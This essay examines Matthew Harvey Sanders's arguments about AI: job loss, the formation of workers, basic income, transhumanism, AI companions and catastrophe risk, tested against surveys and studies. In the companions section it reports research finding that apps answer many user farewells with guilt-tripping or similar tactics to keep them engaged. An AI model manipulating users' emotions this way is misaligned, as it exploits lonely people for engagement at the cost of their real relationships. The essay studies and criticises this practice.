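# Matthew Harvey Sanders on the dangers and promise of artificial intelligence

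## Sanders's two paths and the Catholic view of the person

Matthew Harvey Sanders is the founder and chief executive of Longbeard, a Toronto company that builds artificial intelligence for Catholics. Its main product, Magisterium AI, is a chatbot that answers questions about the faith from a library of Church documents and cites them. ("Magisterium" is the Catholic word for the Church's teaching authority and, by extension, its official teaching.) Sanders also lectures and gives interviews about AI's effect on society. He expects machines to take over most of the work people now do for pay, which could give people back the time to pray, raise children and learn, or could leave them idle and lost. He thinks the outcome will depend on what the people who build and use the machines believe a human being is.

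Sanders came to AI from church administration. He worked with the Archdiocese of Toronto's Office of Spiritual Affairs, and he still quotes his old boss there, Cardinal Thomas Collins. His company, Longbeard, built websites and web applications for the Holy See and for bodies such as the Pontifical Oriental Institute. *Longbeard CEO, Matthew Sanders Talks Magisterium AI, Bridging Faith and Technology* describes this work. In November 2025 Sanders told Nathan Labenz, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *What is Catholic AI?*, that the company was ten years old, but a biographical note to one of his lectures says he launched it in 2023. The dates probably differ because Longbeard dropped its agency work for AI in 2023. It released Magisterium AI that July to widen a testing group, a Catholic news outlet interviewed him, and the traffic crashed the service. An adviser, Father Philip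 Larrey, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more computing capacity, and by Sanders's account the chatbot was running again almost the next day.

Sanders also founded the Builders AI Forum, which brings AI developers together with Church leaders. According to Catholic World Report's *New CEO of Catholic AI group hopes members will be Pope Leo's 'soldiers'*, he started it in October 2024, it held its first major Vatican conference in November 2025, and Vincent Higgins has since become its chief executive.

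In an Advent lecture at St Patrick's Church in Soho, London, on 5 December 2025, Sanders said that he was a builder and left the deep metaphysics to scholars. He also sells the kind of product he recommends. When he spoke to Labenz, Magisterium AI had a free tier and paid plans starting at $3.99 a month. Longbeard has sponsored the Catholic news site Crux for years, as Shiner (2026) disclosed in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, an interview with Sanders for the site. Few people doubt his good faith. Even New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, a hostile Catholic reply to the London lecture, says he is probably sincere and faithful to the Church. But several of his arguments conclude that the Church needs its own AI, and it's worth checking whether that conclusion follows from the earlier steps.

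### What a person is

Those steps begin with Catholic anthropology, the Church's account of what a human being is. In Genesis, God makes man and woman in his own image. Catholic theologians have often located that image in reason and free will, but they hold that people have these in order to know, love and answer God. So a machine doesn't share in the image merely by reasoning well. Sanders illustrates this by saying that an AI can write a theology paper but can't pray, and can calculate the best route but can't choose the good. He says humans are the only creatures God willed for their own sake, a phrase he takes almost word for word from the Second Vatican Council.

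The Church teaches that a person is a single being, body and soul together, rather than a soul using a body. Christians also believe in the Incarnation, that God became a man in Jesus, with ordinary flesh. Sanders reasons that if God took on a body, the body can't be something to escape from.

Sanders told the London audience that the body's limits, including fatigue, illness and death, are part of how people are designed and not a fault in the design, as is the need for other people that comes with those limits. Six months later, he offered something like an argument for this claim in *Navigating AI through Magnifica Humanitas*, an essay for Toronto parishes. Sanders (2026) wrote that a model cannot love because "it has nothing of its own to lay down." Love in this sense means giving up time, comfort or life itself for someone else, which a being with nothing to lose cannot do.

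This works better against machines than it does as a defence of every human limit. It shows that a lover needs something to lose. It doesn't show that anyone needs to lose their memory at eighty. There is also an awkward case inside Christianity, since Christians believe that God loves and has no limits at all. (A Christian would probably answer that this is exactly why the Incarnation matters: God showed his love by taking limits on.)

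The last part of this view is that people have a dignity that doesn't depend on what they produce, if their worth comes from God. Sanders writes that for two centuries people have defined themselves by their work, and that machines are now starting to take over much of it. Of his premises, the one about dignity is the easiest for nonbelievers to accept, because a secular defender of human rights can also hold that a person's worth doesn't depend on output.

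### The golden path and the dark path

Sanders's two futures are built on this picture, though he has not always defined them the same way. He described them in July 2025 to The Catholic Register, a Canadian newspaper, which reported the interview in *There are two divergent roads* (2025). On the golden path, many people deliberately use the time that AI and robots free up to live closer to what God intends. They live nearer to nature and in community, have bigger families, and give more time to art and to life's big questions. The dark path is the crisis that the same free time could bring to people without strong beliefs, along with a possible turn to transhumanism, the movement that seeks to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including death.

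Sanders illustrated the crisis with a man who has lost his job but has been told not to worry about his mortgage. The man has free time and no clear idea who he is, so when a friend is playing a great new game, he thinks he might as well join in for a while. Before long, all his relationships are through a screen. Sanders calls mass unemployment followed by this loss of meaning the "existential cliff".

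That September, at a symposium in Edinburgh, he spoke fairly warmly about the people building AI. According to Catholic World Report's *Church's voice 'vital' in guiding AI's future, symposium experts say* (2025), he said that many heads of the labs were philosophically minded and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both called for regulation. He also said that the labs welcomed the Church's wisdom because they would rather not dictate what an AI world should look like. By December he took a darker view of the labs' lack of direction, telling the London audience that Silicon Valley doesn't know where it is going.

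The London definitions are different too. The golden path is now a vision for technology that lifts the person up instead of replacing him, draws people together instead of isolating them, and points them towards God. On the dark path, people drift into distraction or try to merge with their machines. In July the golden path was a way for people to use their free time, but by December software could be on it too, and Sanders named his own Catholic language model, Ephrem, which Longbeard is developing, as its ultimate application. The change matters because a family could follow the July version without buying or using any AI.

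Sanders consistently says that without evangelization, the world will take the dark path by default because it is the comfortable one. His remedy is what Catholics call formation, the slow shaping of a person's conscience, judgment and character. Yet he told Labenz that most people already have a pretty good sense of what flourishing looks like: little crime, enough food, strong marriages, and parents with time for their children. If so, it isn't obvious why the world needs the Gospel to find it. I think his best answer is that people can recognize a good life without having the strength to choose it, and that formation supplies that strength. That's plausible. It would also make the dark path as much a danger for badly formed Catholics as for anyone else, and it leaves room for other traditions that form character.

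### Transhumanism and the charge of Gnosticism

The London lecture is harshest on transhumanism, which Sanders calls the dominant philosophy quietly guiding much of Silicon Valley and a revival of an ancient heresy, Gnosticism. The Gnostics were religious groups, mostly of the second century, many of which held that a lesser or ignorant god had made the material world and that secret knowledge could free the spirit trapped in it. Sanders sees the same contempt for the body in people who call it "meatware", treat its limits as engineering problems and hope to upload their minds to a computer.

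The comparison fits uploading well, because anyone who expects to survive as a file must think the body was never really part of who they were, which Catholic anthropology denies. But the comparison fits other transhumanist projects badly. Someone who wants a drug against ageing, for example, wants more years in the body. Many transhumanists are also materialists who don't believe in a spirit that could be trapped in a body.

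The theologian Camosy (2026), in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, acknowledges that transhumanism has a foothold in the industry but argues that many people at the AI labs share the Church's pro-human vision. This view of the industry is closer to what Sanders said in Edinburgh than to what he said in London three months later.

Near the end of their conversation, Labenz pressed him on a harder case. Labenz had asked Magisterium AI whether he should take an imaginary drug that would give him a thousand healthy years, and the chatbot advised against it. As Labenz understood the answer, fixing defects one at a time was fine, but the drug would change human nature too radically. He couldn't see where the line fell between curing all diseases and transhumanism.

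Sanders drew the line between restoring and enhancing. He said that if a man loses an arm in an accident and engineers build him a robotic one, they have restored him to his full humanity, and that the same goes for machines that help heal a damaged brain. His example of enhancement was an idea he attributed to the technology executive Alexandr Wang, of waiting to have a child until brain implants are good enough to merge the child with a machine. He added that it all comes down to intention.

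These tests don't settle whether the thousand-year drug is acceptable. The drug involves no machine, and whether it counts as restoration depends on whether ageing is a defect or a part of full humanity, which Sanders didn't say. He told Labenz that beating disease would be great, and he would welcome cures for heart disease, cancer and dementia as restorations. Together, those cures would take patients much of the way to what the drug offers, though each cure would only restore health. Vaccines are also hard to fit into the restoration test, since they give healthy people a resistance they never had. And the intention test seems to permit the drug, which the chatbot advised against, at least for someone who wants the extra centuries to look after the poor.

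In July 2025 he had offered another reason: without purpose, people who lived for two hundred years would still feel empty. That's likely true, but it shows only that a long life isn't enough, not that wanting one is wrong. The theologian Anna Rowlands, who spoke at the Vatican launch of Pope Leo XIV's letter on AI, offers a better distinction. Rowlands (2026) said the Pope warns that AI and transhumanism will not "save" us, and that ideologies go wrong when they treat overcoming human limits as a goal that will. Limits, she said, help people learn compassion, generosity and a healthy dependence on one another. On this view, the number of years matters less than what a person hopes to gain from them. This won't settle every medical case, but it explains better than restoration does why Sanders can welcome cures and still recoil from immortality.

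### What he asked of the Pope, and what he got

Sanders had hoped for such a letter. In July 2025 he told The Catholic Register that the Pope's most important task was to remind people what life and civilization are for and how to measure real progress. He said that if Leo described a flourishing life in practical terms, in an encyclical (a major papal teaching letter) or a similar document, builders could work backwards from the description and point AI and robots at the problems that mattered most. As an example of how he would rank priorities, he told Labenz that he is a big fan of a Mars colony, but perhaps not now, at a cost of trillions, while some people can't eat.

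The Vatican launched the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026, and Sanders was among the technology leaders who attended. Leo bases it on two construction projects from the Bible. The people of Babel raise a tower out of pride and end up scattered and unable to understand each other. The people of Jerusalem rebuild their city's walls together, each with a section to work on. Leo asks his readers neither to demonize technology nor to idolize it. He says it isn't evil in itself but is never neutral in practice, because it takes on the character of those who design, pay for, regulate and use it. He wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to keep it from dominating people. He also writes that human dignity does not depend on anyone's abilities, wealth or position, which is the premise Sanders relies on most.

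Sanders welcomed nearly all of the encyclical. In *A Closer Look at Magnifica Humanitas*, the first of two essays for Toronto parishes, Sanders (2026) drew a rule from the point about neutrality. Before using a tool, people should ask who built it, on what terms, and what it is quietly forming in them. He accepted that the encyclical holds both builders and users responsible. So his own rule applies to Longbeard, and a Catholic dataset doesn't exempt a product from it.

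The encyclical gave Sanders a standard more than a work plan, at least in the passages he quotes. He did some of the working backwards from that standard himself, and arrived at a test that someone could apply to a product. In the second essay, he wrote that a platform serves people well when it leaves them freer, more truthful and more connected to real people.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what goes on inside AI models, also spoke at the launch. Olah (2026) said that developers grow these systems on a vast inheritance of human thought and speech, rather than designing them part by part as engineers design an aeroplane. He also reported signs of introspection, and internal states that work in some ways like joy, fear and grief, though he didn't claim to know what they meant. Pope Leo, however, states in his encyclical that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain. Sanders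 praised Olah's honesty but sided with the Pope, arguing that a simulated inner life is not a soul.

He had been more open to the possibility of machine sentience half a year before. In November 2025 he told Labenz that he didn't believe AI was sentient, but also that Catholics had no agreed definition of consciousness and so no way to test for it. If a machine one day showed every sign of sentience and nobody could prove that it wasn't sentient, he said, people should probably treat it as though it were, partly because cruelty to lifelike things harms the cruel person's soul. By June 2026 he was writing that the next version of a model would not close the gap between imitating love and loving. He had also told Labenz that he lines up with the Pope on such things, which may fully explain the change. Catholics can find a reason in the encyclical to hold the firmer view, but it contains no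 test that Olah's colleagues could run.

### How much risk, and whether anyone can stop

Sanders told Labenz that he expects humanity's distant future to be very bright. He worries that the transition could be rough, because lab chiefs with shareholders and politicians with elections to win both have reasons not to talk about it frankly. He thinks superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, is probably inevitable.

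Sanders doesn't rule out catastrophe. Labenz asked whether a Catholic can even believe in human extinction, since Pope Francis had written that AI might threaten our survival. Sanders replied that Christians have always expected the world to end, but that it would be a sin to hasten the end through folly. He guessed that Francis had in mind a collapse that would set civilization back thousands of years. But he allowed that machines might hunt down every last person, cited Elon Musk's 20% chance of annihilation as a possibility, and worried about angry people with powerful tools. His answer to that last worry is open-source AI, so that no single group holds all the power. Labenz pointed out that this is frightening too, and he has a point, because angry people could also download the open models.

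A month later, in London, Sanders gave a much higher figure. He said recent surveys suggest that the average AI engineer sees a roughly 40% chance of catastrophic, civilizational destruction, and that nobody would drive over a bridge if a structural engineer gave it those odds. The figure probably comes from a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners. Techopedia reported around the end of 2023 that the average AI engineer in that survey put the chance that AI "can destroy the world" at around 40%. The number was therefore about two years old when Sanders called it recent, and "can destroy" is a weaker claim than "leads to destruction".

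The sample also matters, because Amplify surveys engineers who build products with AI, and most of them are fairly new to it. In Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), even those with more than ten years in software had a median of three years in AI. Researchers give much lower figures. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her co-authors polled 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high numbers, but it was still far below 40%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought even this poll leaned towards alarm and pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups that promote effective altruism.

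So the 40% doesn't stand as a summary of expert opinion, but the bridge argument doesn't really need it, because nobody would drive over a bridge with a 5% chance of collapse either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Sanders draws on both views. He tells Catholics to look at a superintelligence and say "You are a tool", and in the same lecture he warns that AI may soon rewrite itself to become smarter, repeatedly, within months or days.

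Despite his warnings about AI, Sanders told the Jesuit magazine *America* in November 2026 that moving ahead with it is "absolutely worth the risk", as Clarke (2026) reported in *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world*. A year earlier he had said that he would encourage the Pope to keep advising a slowdown while governments work out the right rules, but that campaigning for a pause was "a hopeless cause" and the Pope had better uses for his time. He makes a similar argument about individual Catholics, that staying out would reduce the Church's influence without stopping the use of AI. Banning AI tools, he told Shiner, only drives people to accounts that no one in the Church can see or shape.

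The hopelessness comes from the race between the United States and China, which Sanders calls a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players would be better off if both held back, but each gains by pressing on whatever the other does, so both press on. This description fits poorly with his own 40% estimate. If racing carries anything like that chance of destroying everyone, including the winner, each side might prefer to hold back as long as it could be sure the other was doing the same. Governments have sometimes solved such problems of trust and verification, as they did in part with nuclear weapons.

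Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details. The two governments can therefore talk about the danger, which is more than Sanders's picture of the race would suggest, but neither has agreed to build anything more slowly.

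In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Sanders's line that the brakes have been cut is therefore not literally true. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in their response to Amodei (December 2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This estimate is consistent with what Sanders says about holding back alone, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the leading labs, or the two governments, held back together.

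## Lost jobs and what work does for the worker

For Sanders, the existential cliff starts with mass unemployment. In July 2025 he told The Catholic Register that some AI thought leaders were guessing that 30 to 50% of people would end up unemployed, and that he wouldn't be surprised by 80 or 90%. That November, on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that 80% of jobs in the "classical GDP economy" would probably go. He gave no deadline either time. Unemployment and job losses are also different measures, because official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If most jobs vanished and people stopped looking because they could live on state payments, official unemployment could stay quite low.

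Both times he gave competition as the reason. Robots need no benefits and can work almost around the clock, so a company that keeps its human staff will lose to one that replaces them.

Sanders (2026) added dates in *Staying Human*, a lecture to Christian leaders in London on 20 May 2026, which described three horizons. He projected that AI would take over much entry-level office work by 2028. In about five years, it would reach mid-career professionals and, through robots, factory and construction workers. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the mental tasks people can do, may arrive in the same period, and that one person might then do the work of a hundred or more. The third is a "post-work horizon" by 2036, when people may no longer have to work to survive. He said he held these projections loosely.

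### The forecasts and the record so far

For the first horizon, Sanders cites things that have already happened. He says American employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between 2024 and 2025. Two accounts of the lecture, Singarayer (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work and Christian Discernment*, and the organizers' report, Together for the Common Good's *Staying Human* (2026), present this fall as a prediction instead. For the later horizons he relies mostly on technology executives and investors, who know the field but also gain when people believe in it. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, for example, said early in 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, a prediction that can be checked by the end of 2027.

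Sanders told the audience that 73% of AI experts expect the technology to have a positive effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public, and he called the gap an emergency. But if the experts are right, there will be much less job loss to prepare for than he suggests. Later in the lecture he described the same 73% as expecting a broadly positive outcome, which is a different claim, so the statistic is probably weak evidence either way.

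American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), so mass unemployment has not begun. This can't refute Sanders's forecast, which has no deadline. The unemployment rate is also a poor guide to the early stage he describes, because it excludes graduates who give up looking for a first job.

Hiring is a better guide to that stage. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The researchers say the gap comes from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job adverts for entry-level posts was 3 to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly moved in the economy as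 a whole. This is the pattern Sanders expects for the years to 2028, but on a small scale. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the white-collar jobs that the old trend would have produced, and the researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it.

Tests of what AI can do support him much more. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that professionals have already completed, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That rise makes it easy to take his 2028 date for junior office work seriously. But the index only tests projects with a set brief, while most jobs also involve working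 out what the brief should be, dealing with colleagues and answering for mistakes. It also leaves out manual work. And employers may take years to hand over the work that AI can do.

Outside forecasters expect a slower change. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2047. But Sanders's forecast doesn't depend on AI being that good. An employer can replace an average accountant without a machine that outdoes the best people in every profession, so someone could accept the 2050 date and still expect enormous job losses by 2036. The panel's forecasts also predate the autumn's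 models, since the institute collected them in April and May.

A forecast from the consultancy McKinsey contradicts Sanders most directly. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, so even this forecast includes the rough transition that Sanders worries about.

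The disagreement is about what happens after a machine makes each worker more productive. If one lawyer can do the work of five, her firm might dismiss the other four. Or legal help might become so cheap that people buy five times as much of it, and new kinds of work might appear for anyone left over, as they have after earlier inventions. Sanders replies that AI and robots together will be able to do the new work too. This reply is strong only if he is right about both AGI and robots, including when they will arrive. His forecast for 2036 therefore depends on machines that don't exist yet, while his forecast for 2028 depends mostly on companies making more use of the machines they have.

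### What the trainee loses

Sanders's main argument would matter even if job losses were modest. He takes it from *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II's 1981 encyclical on work. Section 6 distinguishes two dimensions of work. The objective dimension, as Sanders explains it, is what the work produces, such as a contract, a diagnosis or a bridge. The subjective dimension is what the work does to the worker. John Paul considers this more important, writing that work is "for man" and not man "for work".

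Sanders also says that people form judgment in junior jobs, because there they get things slightly wrong, have a senior colleague correct them, and feel responsible for a result they couldn't quite have produced alone. So when a company automates its junior jobs, young people lose this formation as well as their income.

Sanders mentions the trainee solicitor only in a list of disappearing jobs, but her case illustrates the argument. Suppose she drafts a shop lease and leaves out a clause that could cost the client his business. Her supervisor catches the mistake, she goes home embarrassed, and she never makes it again. Over several years she also learns to tell when a client is hiding something and when a legal plan is still shabby. Suppose the firm gives the lease to an AI instead. The client gets a sound lease, sooner and for less money. By any measure of output nothing has gone wrong,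 and the state could replace the trainee's salary. But she never becomes a partner like the one in another of Sanders's examples, who has to decide whether to take a case that would pay the bills but trouble her conscience.

The market is unlikely to fix this. According to National Catholic Register's *AI to Gen Z*, 43% of chief executives in an April 2026 survey by the Oliver Wyman Forum planned to cut junior posts over the next two years in favour of more senior ones. Someone has to train the senior staff of 2040, but a firm that keeps paying trainees it doesn't need risks losing them to a rival as soon as they become useful. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others.

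The premise about junior jobs is the most open to doubt. It fits law and medicine well, but plenty of jobs teach very little after the first month, and some wear people down. In their Labor Day statement, the American bishops (USCCB (2026)) call work a form of participation in God's creation, but they also report that about a quarter of the labour force are low-wage workers, 72% of whom lack stable and secure jobs. Many of these workers already have reason to complain about the subjective dimension of their work. John Paul's distinction gives a reason to object to degrading work however much it produces. It also means that automating a bad job might do the worker good, provided something better follows.

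Sanders's own advice also conflicts with the argument. A month after the lecture, he wrote for Toronto parishes that Catholics should let AI do the real drudgery, including "the first rough draft", so that they have more time for judgment and relationships. But the first rough draft is the trainee's job, and she learns by writing it badly and being corrected. The advice makes sense for the partner, who has already had years of correction, though it could harm a beginner. Sanders doesn't distinguish between the two.

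He also allows that AI may have automated the senior roles by 2035, and says that this deepens the question rather than settling it. It also changes the argument, because if the firm no longer needs partners, it no longer needs trainees to produce them, and the only reason left for forming the young woman's judgment is that it's good for her. A Catholic can easily accept that reason, because the Church holds that her worth never lay in her usefulness to the firm, but it will be harder to get the firm to pay for her training.

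### The four marks and the Stanford finding

In the same lecture Sanders proposed four marks of what must remain human. Judgment under moral weight covers decisions that put someone's life, dignity or future at stake, such as a prison sentence, a redundancy or a risky operation. Presence with the suffering is what a chaplain offers at a bedside, or a teacher offers by staying after class because a child is hesitating at the door. Formation of conscience and character includes parenting, mentoring and religious instruction. The givenness of community means the ties that people receive rather than optimize, such as those with a neighbour they didn't choose who turns up needing help. He wants every seminary and training programme to ask whether it prepares people for these things or for tasks that machines will soon do better.

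Together for the Common Good writes at one point that the subjective dimension of work "cannot" be automated, and at another that it "should not" be. The first claim is close to true by definition, since nobody can have a machine learn from their mistakes for them. But a hospital can buy a robot to sit with a dying man, and the only objection then is that it should not. People in Sanders's audience asked whether the rich would end up with human carers and everyone else with machines. He accepted that this was a serious challenge, and said that people need formation and discipline to choose messy human relationships over easier substitutes. That may help a family deciding how to look after a grandmother, but it doesn't help a patient whose care home has already chosen machines.

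Sanders supports the first mark with data from the Stanford AI Index for 2026. He reports that AI has raised productivity by 14 to 26% in customer support and software development, but that the gains are "weaker or negative in tasks requiring more judgment". He thinks the market is discovering by trial and error a boundary that theology drew 45 years ago. He calls Church teaching, the Pope and the productivity data three independent witnesses to this boundary, though the Pope's view is hardly independent of Church teaching.

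Productivity data can't show what work does for the worker, because productivity measures output, which belongs to the objective dimension of work. If an AI tool slows down a manager facing a hard decision, the tool is bad at helping her produce decisions, but the productivity figure doesn't measure her character or how making the decision affected her.

It may also reflect only the limits of the tools people had at the time. Sanders quotes the same index for a rise in AI agents' success on multi-step tasks from 12% to 66% in one year, and there's no obvious reason why judgment should be the one skill that doesn't improve. He also supplies a counterexample from Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, who said he went home "fairly depressed" after seeing AI agents finish in hours or days work that would have taken people with doctorates in finance weeks or months. Some of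 that work presumably took judgment. Sanders also accepts that AI can already match or beat the average doctor at many diagnoses, which are weighty judgments.

Sanders's argument is stronger without the finding, because tying the four marks to a productivity figure gives people a reason to abandon them as soon as the figure improves. Even if an AI made every legal decision more wisely than any partner by 2030, the trainee would still have missed the years that would have made her wise, and a client whose life was ruined by a decision would still want a person to answer for it. When Sanders says that AI can map the precedents but can't carry the weight, he is talking about responsibility, not accuracy.

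### Basic income

If jobs disappear on the scale Sanders expects, people will need another source of money. The usual proposal is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work. In September 2025 Sanders called the idea "hollow". Two months later Labenz asked him whether the Church might support an income that let people opt out of paid work, and he said it would be necessary. He later combined the two views in the London lecture, saying that a basic income is probably the least bad way to distribute money once work no longer does, but that it is "necessary and insufficient" because it replaces the wage and does nothing for the subjective dimension of work. His emphasis changed more than his view did, since a payment can be both hollow and necessary.

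He is more critical of Elon Musk's version, in which everyone enjoys a "universal high income" and works only the way people now play sports or video games. Sanders calls this despair dressed as utopia. He told Labenz that a universal high income would be great, but he objects to the idea that people with no need to work will automatically have something to live for.

Sanders cites the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, whose evidence partly supports him. In *Man's Search for Meaning*, Frankl recalled treating young unemployed people for depression in the 1930s. He persuaded them to volunteer in libraries, youth organizations and adult education, and their depression lifted, although they were as poor and hungry as before. This is one doctor's recollection, not a trial, but it suggests that income and meaning can be separate, as Sanders says. It also suggests that people can find meaning in unpaid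 work, in which case a basic income would at least give them the time to find it.

Sanders told his audience that no government programme has ever given a person a vocation. That may be true, but governments have long paid people to follow one, for example in schools and hospitals. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal from Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, to put full employment ahead of cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Much of that work falls under Sanders's second and third marks, and it would come with colleagues, supervisors and people who depended on the result. Sanders discusses basic income as a response to lost wages but doesn't consider creating jobs this way. By his standard, job creation looks like the better policy, at least for people young enough to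 need the formation that work provides.

### The parish, and who pays

The hopeful side of this is the golden path as Sanders first described it. In July 2025 he said that the present economy keeps both parents working constantly and takes them away from their main purpose of worshipping God and serving others. Talking to Labenz, he imagined parents watching their children grow up and taking a bigger part in their education. People would have time to work out what they were born to do. They would make things because they wanted to, and buyers would pay extra for handmade work because a human had made it. He calls this the "Etsy economy", after the online marketplace for handmade goods.

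By May 2026 Sanders had lowered his expectations of the Etsy economy. He told the London audience that it is real but "does not scale to a civilisation" and doesn't answer the question of meaning. He now emphasises the parish more. For most of England's history, he said, the parish church stood at the centre of a settlement where neighbours knew each other and had obligations to each other. He admits that those villages could be poor, cruel and narrow-minded. But if earning a living no longer structures the day, he thinks only something local, physical and shared will. He appeals to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the most local level competent to make them, and says that meaning handed down by states and platforms would only be management.

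People at the London events compared the coming change to the closing of Britain's heavy industry, which left whole communities with dependency, disorientation and anger. Those communities had parish churches too, which shows that a church building and a congregation aren't enough. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the towns also lost their income, while Sanders is imagining parishes whose members have time and enough to live on. Still, a parish that meant to replace the trainee's office would have to give her real responsibilities and somebody willing to tell her when she made mistakes. It would also have to find a place for neighbours who don't believe in God, since they will lose their jobs at the same rate as everyone else.

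All of these hopes depend on somebody paying for them. In July 2025 Sanders hoped that AI and robots would create enough prosperity that it would "trickle down" and cover people's basic needs. But he expects job losses because competition will force companies to dismiss everyone they can, and the same competition would discourage them from sharing the savings with the people they dismissed. Competition might pass some of the savings on as lower prices, but lower prices don't help a family with no income.

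In London he sounded much less relaxed about wealth. He quoted Leo XIII's complaint of 1891 that a few very rich men had laid a yoke on the labouring poor, and said that a few very rich men now control the systems that will reshape everyone's work. He urged Christians to ask who benefits and who bears the cost. Together for the Common Good reports that when the audience asked who would fund redistribution, and whether governments could realistically tax the leading AI companies, the answer was that governments and the companies would probably have to negotiate. Members of Parliament and peers who met him the next day pointed out that markets alone would give nobody a reason to share the gains. Sanders had said in the lecture that the crisis of the post-work era would be one of meaning and not of poverty, but that is true only if the negotiations go well.

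Sanders's favourite historical example, the London dock strike of 1889, makes the difficulty clearer. 130,000 men struck for sixpence an hour, and Cardinal Henry Manning, then 81, helped to settle the dispute. Sanders admires Manning for having had no leverage except moral authority. But the dockers had plenty of leverage, because ships couldn't unload without them. People whose labour nobody needs can't win anything by striking. They would still have their votes, which is a good reason to settle the taxes before 2036.

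## AI companions and a chatbot for evangelization

Sanders expects technology companies to fill the empty hours of people without jobs. He told his London audience in December 2025 that the secular answer to mass unemployment is a basic income plus endless digital distraction. The "metaverse", a virtual world that people enter through a headset or screen, would keep them busy while machines did the work. AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants, would substitute for the relationships they were too isolated to build. He calls this arrangement a "roundabout" because people circle in it and never get anywhere.

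### Digital phantoms

Companies can tailor a companion or a virtual world to each user, so that it remembers his birthday, never has a bad day and makes no demands on him. Sanders calls what people would meet in these worlds "digital phantoms". Marriage takes more effort, and he fears that a man who gets used to the companion will lose patience with his wife.

A Catholic whose life had moved online would lose the sacraments as well as company. The Church believes God gives grace through these rites, which require people to be in the same place. A priest can't baptize anyone over a video call, and nobody can receive Communion from a screen.

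The laid-off man in Sanders's example began his slide into life on a screen with a friend's computer game. But the friend is a real person, who might notice if the man stopped turning up. The worrying step is the later one, from a friend on a screen to a machine on a screen, and losing a job doesn't explain it. Perhaps years of typed messages make the machine feel normal. In any case, plenty of people have taken that step while employed. The bioethicist Father Michael Baggot, in *AI Companions*, writes that platforms such as Replika and Character.AI reach hundreds of millions of people. He thinks the attraction is attention that is available at any hour and seems to know the user's history better than the neighbours do. (Baggot also sits on Magisterium AI's scholarly advisory board, according to On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, so he isn't a neutral observer of Sanders's alternative.)

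Researchers have begun to test how AI companions affect loneliness, and some of the results are good. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors compared a short session with a companion to other ways of spending the time. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a separate week-long study, loneliness fell again after each day's session. The relief came largely from feeling heard.

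*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports a longer experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to leave them less dependent on the chatbot. The people who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot.

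These findings can both be right, since a companion might make a bad evening easier and still do harm over a year. Sanders's argument depends more on how much time people spend with each other than on how lonely they feel. Loneliness is part of what pushes people to go out and look for company. A companion that relieved it without bringing them into contact with other people could do the damage he fears, even if their scores on a loneliness questionnaire improved. The evidence on time spent with other people tends to support him, but it shows only a correlation.

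The evidence for his complaint about design is firmer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and his co-authors examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps answered roughly four in ten with an attempt to keep the user there, such as making him feel guilty or hinting at news he was about to miss. One of the six, a wellness app, never did this. Companies can therefore choose whether to use such tactics, and Sanders's hopes for his own product depend on their having that choice.

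### Whether anyone is there

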